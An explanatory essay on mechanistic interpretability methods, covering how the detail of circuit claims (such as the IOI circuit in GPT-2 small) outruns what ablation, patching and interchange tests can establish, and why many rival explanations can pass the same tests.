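# Matching the detail of mechanistic interpretability claims to what experiments can test

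## What makes a claim about a network's workings too fine for its test?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by describing its parts and the steps they carry out. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't design those steps. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what the weights compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits that work into three stages: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses.

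A mechanistic claim states which internal parts of a network produce a behavior, and how. Its grain is the amount of detail it commits to, and a finer claim rules out more rival accounts. A hypothesis can easily be more detailed than an experiment can test. For example, a team may find that switching off a group of neurons ruins a model's answers, and then write that each neuron in the group stands for a particular concept. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework for judging this kind of research, describes the gap as one between a number and a sentence. The number is the experiment's measurement, and the sentence is the write-up's interpretation, which can go well beyond the measurement even when the measurement is sound.

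### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research is about transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and other current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

In between, each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer of the network reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

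$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have made their addition. So the vector at any depth is the starting encoding plus everything that earlier components have written (leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalization). That sum is what makes experiments on single components practical: a researcher can take one term out, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the network run on.

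The attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at that position and each earlier one. It copies across a larger share of a position's value when that position's key fits the query better, and it is said to "attend to" the positions with large shares. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It feeds the vector through a wide row of neurons, each of which outputs one number, and writes a combination of those numbers back.

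Heads and neurons may be the wrong parts to study, though they are the obvious choice because the architecture supplies them. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole vector, and the amount of it present at a given moment may track a concept such as refusal.

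### Three ways to intervene

Watching a network run cannot show that it uses a given part, so researchers change the part and see what happens to the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over some set of prompts, or to the value it had on another prompt (resampling). The researcher then measures how much performance on the behavior drops. A drop shows that the behavior depended on the component, but not what the component represents.

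Activation patching needs two inputs that usually differ in only one respect. The researcher runs the model on both, replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from the other, and measures how the output changes.

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's residual stream to change its behavior, for example to make it more likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a vector that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

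All three need a readout, a number that scores the effect. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a rival answer.

### The IOI circuit

The field's standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

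Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that produces the behavior. They worked backwards from the logits using a refinement of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, replaced one head's activation with its activation from a similar prompt with three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their original values. They then recorded the resulting value at a chosen later receiver, such as the logits or another head's query. In a final run, they set only the receiver to its recorded value and used any fall in the logit difference to measure how much the path from the head to the receiver mattered.

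The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. At the end of the sentence, Name Mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A few layers earlier, S-Inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) lower the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, "John", by writing into their queries. Heads in still earlier layers detect that "John" has occurred twice. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from the S-Inhibition heads to those queries, the Name Movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

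### Five axes of grain

A claim about this circuit can be coarse or fine in five respects: where the parts are, what they represent, how they affect one another, which inputs the claim covers, and how large the claimed effect is.

A claim about where something happens in a network can be coarse, such as "the last few layers", or finer, such as "head 9.9" (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Naming the connection from head 8.6 into head 9.9 is finer still, and naming a single direction in head 8.6's output is about as fine as claims get.

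Claims tend to grow in content without anyone noticing. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* rates the slide from "head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit" to "head 9.9 is a name mover" as the field's most common silent overclaim. The two look similar, but the first requires only that removing the head changes the output, while the second asserts a role. Wang and colleagues tested that role separately. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's own weights as if the head attended perfectly to that name, and checked whether the name was among the top five logits. This happened in over 95% of cases for each of the three Name Movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

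Relations are the effects that components have on each other, shown as arrows in the diagram. The claim "S-Inhibition heads change the Name Movers' queries" specifies a relation, while "Both kinds of head matter" leaves open whether either kind affects the other.

The inputs are easy to forget because the person who wrote the prompts takes them for granted. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Even within prompts of that kind, the published circuit accounts fairly well for how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task but poorly for how it fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) sorted IOI prompts by whether the full model got them right. With every head outside the circuit set to its average, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered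 correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On fresh prompts, restoring some of the omitted heads raised agreement on the model's wrong answers from 14.2% to 75.1%, while lowering agreement on its correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

Finally, a claim can be too fine about the size of an effect. "These heads account for 87% of the logit difference" is compatible with very few effects, unlike "Head 9.9 matters," which is compatible with almost any. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes reporting every such figure as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution may change the figure, even if both measurements are accurate.

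### When a claim is too fine

The resolution of a test is the set of rival accounts it can distinguish, and it can distinguish two accounts only if they predict different results. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does reveal one. Without the magnet, "both are plain iron" and "one is magnetized" are in the same equivalence class, a set of rivals that the available tests cannot separate.

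A claim is too fine for its test when it excludes a rival explanation that predicts the same results. The claim may still be true, but the test gives no reason to prefer it to the rival.

In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when the rest of the network is knocked out. The 26-head circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the 87% figure. They also tried a smaller circuit, without the Negative Name Movers (heads that push the right name down) or the Backup Name Movers (heads that take over when the main Name Movers are gone). It came within 0.1. Because the smaller circuit is at least as faithful, "the model uses the Backup heads" is too fine a claim for a faithfulness test. They then knocked out the same heads in the smaller circuit and in the full model.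 The full model performed much better, so the smaller circuit was missing something, and the claim about the Backup heads is reasonable for this second test.

### A ladder of claims about one circuit

The six claims below are about how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". They are ordered from coarse to fine, and the finer claims have less evidence.

1. *Late layers matter.* This commits to a rough place and to an effect of some size. It excludes only those accounts in which the late layers could go missing without harm, and one crude ablation would be enough to test it.

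2. *Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 push the right name up.* The claim adds particular heads and the sign of their effect. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits, only a few heads made much difference. These three raised the logit difference, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. An account in which all the late heads contribute a little each is now out.

3. *The S-Inhibition heads make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name.* Now there is a relation. The rival is that the S-Inhibition heads matter by some other route, and path patching into the Name Movers' queries bears directly on that.

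4. *What the S-Inhibition heads pass on is mainly the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser degree its identity.* This is a claim about content, and it needed new data. Wang and colleagues made prompts in which the position information was original or inverted and the identity information was original, random or inverted, six combinations in all, and patched the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from each. The logit difference came out close to $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$. Here $p$ is 1 for original and −1 for inverted position, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or inverted identity. The mean error was 7% of the baseline. What "position" amounts to is less clear. Lengthening the start of the sentence, with the distance between the two "Johns" unchanged, left the logit difference where it was (3.56 before, 3.57 after), which suggests a relative position, but Wang and colleagues say that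 they have no complete answer.

5. *These 26 heads are all the heads the model uses for the task.* The earlier claims were about particular parts, and this one is about everything else as well. It did not survive testing. A search for awkward combinations found sets of heads whose removal drove the circuit and the full model apart by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even the words "all the heads" leave a good deal out, because the circuit has no MLPs in it, and the model can't do the task once every MLP after the first layer is gone.

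6. *The model finds the repeated name, strikes it out and outputs the one that remains, and it runs no other procedure.* This adds an algorithm and its uniqueness. Wang and colleagues tried prompts with an extra sentence that repeated "Mary" too. The model's preference for the wrong name rose from 0.7% of prompts to 23.4%, which fits a procedure that relies on spotting duplicates. But with both names struck out the procedure has nothing left to output, and the model still favored the right name in over three quarters of the prompts. Something else is helping. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* grades the evidence for the individual heads as strong and the evidence for the procedure as moderate, with its uniqueness not established. It leaves open whether "indirect object identification" is even the right name for the job, since the circuit might serve some broader way of working out who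 a sentence refers to.

The claims do not get harder to test in even steps. Claims two to four each need one more well-chosen experiment. The fifth needs a search, and 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Tests on random subsets and on whole classes of heads both suggested that the circuit was complete, but a search aimed at finding counterexamples showed that it wasn't. The sixth is harder still because there is no list of rival explanations to test.

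### Precision

Words like "explains" raise a further difficulty. Dmitry Vaintrob writes in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." His deliberately silly example is an n-gram model, a table of counts that predicts the next word from how often each word followed the last two or three in some body of text. Vaintrob notes that such a table recovers almost all of the improvement in loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model. By that measure the table explains Llama, yet it predicts text worse than GPT-1 or a much smaller transformer. The small remaining improvement in loss contains most of what separates a good language model from a bad one.

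Measurements on individual words show the same thing in more detail. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the log-probability each model gave a word from the word's frequency, its probability estimated from five-word sequences, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the best point in training, these three quantities accounted for 86–98% of the variance, and after the first few steps they never accounted for less than half. The fit peaks early and then declines, most of all in the largest models, over the same stretch of training in which those models pull ahead on benchmarks.

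Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, matched a transformer's top prediction with n-gram rules 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. For each context, the method picks the rule that comes closest to the model's own prediction. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation because it gives no way to know in advance which rule will fit. These claims are precise about the size of an effect but don't specify where in the network it arises or how the network's parts relate to each other.

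An interpretation also shouldn't have to cover every bit of noise in the weights, or a circuit that memorized one quotation from obscure fan fiction, even though that circuit lowers the loss a little. Vaintrob proposes that researchers choose and state a loss higher than the trained model's, sample weights near the trained ones that give that loss, and test the interpretation on the degraded model. The sampling should discard circuits that take a lot of information to specify but improve the loss very little. For a narrow finding like the IOI circuit, Vaintrob sees nothing wrong with testing the trained model as it is. The choice of loss begins to matter when a researcher describes a result as a full account of a behavior. On the ladder, that happens at the fifth rung, with 13% of the logit difference still missing.

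## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

The sixth claim on the IOI ladder, that GPT-2 small runs one particular procedure and no other, was hard to test because nobody can list the other procedures it might be running. Researchers can list the alternatives for a very small network, and those who tried found an enormous number.

They were checking identifiability, a term from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues also allow for a weaker version, identifiability up to an equivalence class, in which the evidence determines which class contains the true value but not which member of the class it is. Identifiability therefore depends on the available tests as well as on the object, as with the iron filings that can be told apart only with a magnet.

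### Listing every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation of such a network consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and a mapping from the gates to neurons. Two explanations of the same behavior at the same level of detail are incompatible if they have different algorithms or map the same algorithm to different neurons.

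Interpretability researchers reach explanations by two routes. One is "where-then-what": find a circuit that reproduces the behavior, then work out what its parts compute. The IOI work went roughly this way. The other is "what-then-where": write down a candidate algorithm, then search the network for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Uniqueness can fail at either step of either route, which gives four questions:

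- Does only one circuit reproduce the behavior?
- Does that circuit have only one interpretation?
- Does only one algorithm fit the network?
- Does that algorithm fit in only one place?

Circuits were judged by circuit error, the share of inputs on which running the circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, gives a different output from running the full network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero. An interpretation of a circuit also had to be consistent, meaning that translating some neurons' activations into gate values and then applying the next gate gives the same result as letting the network compute the next neuron and translating its activation.

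For algorithms, the criterion was interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is activation patching scored against a prediction. The researcher picks a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, runs the algorithm on $b$ with one intermediate variable $V$ set to its value on $s$, does the same in the network with the matching neurons $H$, and checks whether the outputs agree. Over all pairs of the $N$ possible inputs,

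$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Alg}(b;\,V\leftarrow V_s)=\mathrm{Net}(b;\,H\leftarrow H_s)\big]$$

A score of 1 means that every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts.

The answer to all four questions was no. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also worked from algorithm to network, testing where a candidate algorithm could fit. They tried only two candidates, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements.

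### Two readings of one circuit

For example, Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent interpretations of one perfect circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. The circuit's two first-layer neurons, called P and Q here, are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To read a neuron as a logic gate, an analyst has to choose a cutoff and count activations above it as 1. For P, a cutoff of −0.003 makes the neuron a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1), and a cutoff of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). For Q, the corresponding cutoffs are 0.230 and 0.693.

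| Inputs | Activation of P and of Q | P as NAND, Q as NOR | P as NOR, Q as NAND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | high | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

On either reading, the network outputs 1 when the NAND neuron is on and the NOR neuron is off, which is XOR. Both readings pass the same tests, but they differ on which neuron computes NAND and which computes NOR.

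An intervention would separate them. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0 and 0 but gives P the middle activation it has on 0 and 1. If P is the NAND gate, it still counts as on, and so does Q, so the output should stay at 0. If P is the NOR gate, it has just switched off while Q is on, and the output should become 1. The network can't do both. No ordinary input produces this combination, so no amount of ordinary data would settle the matter. (A third account fits the table too: both neurons track how many inputs are on. The search could not return that one, because it only allowed variables with two values.)

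The raw counts therefore somewhat overstate how many explanations compete. The first two interpretations on the published list differ only in what the output neuron would do if both of the neurons feeding it were off, which no input causes. Far fewer interpretations pass interchange tests than pass consistency tests. For this same network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas of the permitted depth, and four of them reached perfect IIA, in 12 placements. One of the four is another with its gates negated, so those two are hardly rivals. But some of the remaining explanations do disagree about location. The formula "x or y, and not both" fits with its OR gate in either of two neurons.

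The number of passing explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Each median excludes networks in which they found none. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

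### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into the rungs of a causal ladder, and the lower two rungs also differ in whether anyone intervenes. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their running example.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
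| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | A classifier can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model itself uses that information |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
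| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal on this run | What would happen on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often make such claims anyway, most commonly from patching experiments. A patching experiment shows that changing certain components shifts the output on average over a set of prompts. Papers then describe those components as "the mechanism", which implies that the behavior needs them and that no others could produce it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces part of the confusion to the field's name. In its narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" implies a causal explanation, but current work in the field rarely refers to causality.

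To estimate how common the step is, Joshi and colleagues had a language model rate 186 claims from 50 papers twice, once for the rung the method reaches and once for the rung the wording implies. The wording was higher in 53.5% of the claims that could be scored. It was one rung too high in 41.1%, typically because patching was described with words like "performs" or "encodes", and two rungs too high in 12.4%. When seven models repeated the ratings, they agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, where 1 is perfect agreement). Recoding claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the" lowers the 53.5% to 47%. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how readers might take the wording, and they don't treat it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

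The criticism of the wording seems right, but the ladder is an awkward way to make it. The rating scheme puts "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung because the phrase implies uniqueness. But Joshi and colleagues recognize elsewhere in the same paper that uniqueness is a separate matter, since a test can be on the correct rung and still fail to rule out rival explanations.

The gap between the upper two rungs is also narrower for a neural network than for a patient in a drug trial. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else, including any random seed, held fixed, whereas no one can both give a patient the drug and withhold it under identical conditions. For a claim about activations on a single prompt, that rerun is essentially the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues reply that standard patching comes without a structural model,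 an account of how the variables depend on each other and of what stays fixed. This objection is strongest when the claim is about a human concept, such as what the model would have done had it not "registered" the user's anger, because the researcher then has to assume which activations make up the concept.

### From toy networks to large ones

Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, so the evidence about scale is indirect. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger perceptron to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only its small final layers. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

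However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per network fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then leveled off. Computing more gates leaves a network less spare capacity for duplicate explanations. Language models are very large but also learn many tasks, and the toy results don't show which of these affects the number of explanations more.

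The toy circuits had to be perfect to pass, but researchers accept language-model circuits that are only approximately faithful, such as the IOI circuit at 87%. Any circuit that passes the strict test also passes the looser one, so lowering the threshold can only add rival circuits. The limited direct evidence suggests that the problem persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong" non-uniqueness for two faithful circuits that share few of their connections.

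### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers would not see this as a problem. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the model, and several explanations can do that equally well. Méloux and colleagues themselves mention a precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but yield identical predictions, and physicists don't worry about which is true.

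*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself. This is a good reason not to demand one explanation for all purposes, but it doesn't account for the toy results, because Méloux and colleagues held the level of abstraction fixed.

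The comparison with mechanics works only if the surviving explanations agree about everything anyone might want to know. The two readings of P and Q agree on every ordinary input but disagree once somebody changes P. Either is good enough for predicting the network's answers, but a user who plans to edit P needs to know which is right. In language models, the evidence is mixed even on the narrower question of whether the explanations are functionally interchangeable. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* were, but those in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not.

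Joshi and colleagues make a similar reply to the pragmatists. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about a further goal only if the test rules out explanations that would fail at that goal. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt. More usefully, they suggest that which explanations count as equivalent depends on the task. A yes-or-no classifier with a flat boundary works equally well after any rotation, stretching or shifting of the activation space, because the boundary stays flat. Steering may require finding only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within it.

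So requiring a unique explanation is generally too strict. For most purposes, it is enough to check whether the explanations that pass the tests differ in ways that matter for the intended use. A realist, who thinks that the network runs one true algorithm and wants to know which one, needs a stricter standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by a group that includes Méloux, observes that such a researcher needs identifiability most, because the evidence has to single out that algorithm.

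### Assumptions that shrink the class

Explanations that pass the same tests can also be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity and sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If only one component is set to zero, the output still equals $X$. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ therefore all have zero error, and a preference for small circuits leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. No tiebreaker that treats the two components alike can separate them, because swapping them leaves the system unchanged.

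It can also be hard to tell whether a circuit is minimal. Many search methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the behavior survives. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that there are infinitely many cases in which such greedy searches stop too early. In the simplest one, three components compute $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $v_3 = x$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the output is $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the output is $x$. Removing $v_1$ gives 0, removing $v_2$ gives $2x$, and removing $v_3$ gives 0, so the search keeps all three. But $v_3$ alone is enough, because $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel. To discover this, a search has to remove components in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component.

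Another option is to restrict the kind of explanation allowed, but the test result can then depend mostly on the restriction. Interchange tests rely on a theory from *Causal Abstraction* (2023), in which an algorithm describes a network if the two have the same counterfactual behavior under some alignment between their states. Researchers usually allow only linear alignments, which in practice means rotating the activation space before choosing which coordinates to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output.

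Their experiments went beyond the theorem to include networks that can't do the task. They tried to align language models with 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm for IOI, whose one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible non-linear alignment reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. For the largest model, linear alignments came close to 100% only after full training.

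The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare the alignment in the proof to extreme overfitting. In practice, their flexible alignments failed to fit one deliberately odd algorithm on a separate task. Its score stayed near 50%, which they attribute to the alignment's limited capacity. Still, the IOI scores came from held-out prompts, and a test that a random network passes can't show that a trained one runs the algorithm.

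That suggests a partial check on the linear assumption. If a class of alignments fits a random network as well as the trained one, the class is too flexible to support the claim. On IOI, the non-linear alignments fail this check and the linear ones pass. But passing doesn't show that the model stores the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. For those concepts, searching only linear alignments would rule out the correct explanation along with the incorrect ones.

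The remaining option is to add tests, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends where a network has several sufficient pathways. In the case of the two copies, setting $A$ to 1 and leaving $B$ alone makes the output 1 whatever $X$ is. The circuit $\{B\}$ predicts that the output will still equal $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A,B\}$ remains. As long as some candidate passes every test, further tests can remove rivals but never add any. Unlike a preference for simplicity, they remove rivals on the basis of evidence. The right tests are obvious with two components, but in a large network the backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that expose them is still an open problem.

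## What does removing a component show?

Ablation, which means removing a component to see whether a behavior suffers, is usually the easiest test to add, but its result doesn't reliably show whether the component mattered. Removal can damage the behavior even when the component carries no information about the question at hand, and it can have no effect even when the model was relying on the component.

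### Three kinds of removal

To remove a neuron from a running network, researchers replace its output with another number, because the later layers still require an input there. What the experiment tests depends on the number they choose.

We can write a neuron's activation on a prompt $x$ as $a(x)=\mu+d(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over some set of prompts and $d(x)$ is its deviation from that average. If we assume for simplicity that each unit of activation adds $w$ to the readout, the three kinds of ablation lower the readout by different amounts.

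| Replacement value | Fall in the readout | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $w\,(\mu+d(x))$ | Dependence on everything the neuron outputs, including the part that is the same on every prompt |
| Average over a set of prompts | $w\,d(x)$ | Dependence on how this prompt differs from the average one |
| Value on another prompt $x'$ (resampling) | $w\,(d(x)-d(x'))$ | Dependence on how this prompt differs from that one |

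Setting a neuron's output to zero can do more than remove the information it carries. If a neuron outputs about 2.5 on every prompt, the later layers learned their weights with that constant present, and zeroing it can disrupt them badly. This damage isn't evidence that the neuron carries information about the prompt, because its output barely changes from one prompt to another.

Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, but the average may be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron outputs 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, its average over a balanced set is 0, which occurs on no sentence at all. Resampling avoids this by using a value from a real run, and the result then depends heavily on the donor prompt, the one that supplies the value. Another plural sentence supplies the same 1 and changes nothing, while a singular one changes the neuron's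 output by 2. By picking donors that differ from the original in a single respect, a researcher can test for a single kind of content. The test can't detect anything that all the donors share with the original. If every donor is an English sentence, for example, resampling can't show whether the neuron responds to English. (The kind of ablation can also change the faithfulness score of a whole circuit.)

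### When removing a part changes nothing

In the earlier example of two components that each copy the input, zeroing one copy left the output unchanged. The same thing happens if the output is $\min(1, a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, since zeroing either $a$ or $b$ still gives 1.

| Removed | $a+b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When two components together produce the entire output but each can compensate for the loss of the other, removing them one at a time makes both seem irrelevant. So if a single ablation has no effect, the component may be irrelevant, or something else may be compensating for it.

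Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, scores this kind of dependence between two neurons as

$$I(i,j)=\Delta(\{i,j\})-\Delta(\{i\})-\Delta(\{j\})$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the fall in the readout after an intervention on the set $S$. In the example above, $I = 1-0-0 = 1$. The score can also be negative. If the output were the product $ab$, removing either part would remove everything, so $I = 1-1-1 = -1$, and adding up the single ablations would credit the two parts with 200% of the output. Single ablations add up to the effect of removing the pair only when the score is zero.

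In the $\min$ example, $b$ does the same thing whether or not $a$ is present. In language models, some components change their behavior when another is removed, which researchers call self-repair. For example, let the output be $a+b$ with $b=1-a$, where $a=1$ and $b=0$ on a normal run. Removing $a$ raises $b$ to 1, so the output stays at 1. This is harder to spot than ordinary redundancy because $b$ is inactive on the normal run and removing it alone has no effect. A researcher who removes $a$ while holding $b$ at 0 will see the output fall from 1 to 0, and that drop is $a$'s own contribution. Path patching in the IOI work likewise held the other heads fixed.

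The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are a real case of compensation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described another, the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model compensate for an ablated one. Yavuz takes the two findings to suggest that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role. It can also measure something other than what the researcher intended. When the rest of the network runs freely after the ablation, the fall in the readout measures how much worse the model does without the component, which may be much less than the component contributes when it is present.

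In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to switch off many neurons before a language model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they describe facts as reaching the output by several paths. If a model works this way, we should expect switching off one neuron to leave the answer correct, whether or not that neuron helps produce it.

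Very large ablations can also have little effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. On each pass they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They take this as evidence that few neurons account for most of the computation at any moment. A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the result doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable. A small rise in loss can also hide a larger drop in ability, as Vaintrob's n-gram example showed.

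### Goodfire's "Lion King" neurons

Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and their paper accompanies an essay the company published in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a "working hypothesis" that a network's own neurons are readable units, which researchers can study without first training a second model to untangle them. Others dispute this, including inneratom-ai (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports that, across 23 open models, larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total.

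One demonstration in the essay is a good test case for what ablation shows. As Yavuz describes it, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Goodfire picked out 18 "Lion King" neurons with an attribution graph, an estimated map of which parts of the network influenced which others on a given prompt. Removing those neurons changes the model's answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

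Goodfire has a commercial interest in results like this one. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that the company had talked with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The commercial interest is a reason to examine the controls closely, but it is not evidence against the result.

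The random control shows that removing just any 18 neurons from those layers isn't enough to produce confused output. Yavuz calls the demonstration a genuine causal experiment and the control appropriate. But the control is a weak test. Goodfire chose its 18 neurons because they seemed influential on this prompt, so finding that they have a much larger effect than random neurons mostly confirms that the selection method works.

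Several other explanations fit the same result. Four of the neurons might produce the whole effect, with the other 14 contributing nothing. Removing a different set might have the same effect. The neurons might also supply a constant that the model needs for riddles in general and have no particular connection to the film. Yavuz notes that the public write-up doesn't report how Goodfire settled on 18, how it removed the neurons or what subsets of the group do. The removal method matters because, if it was zero ablation, the neurons could still be supplying such a constant.

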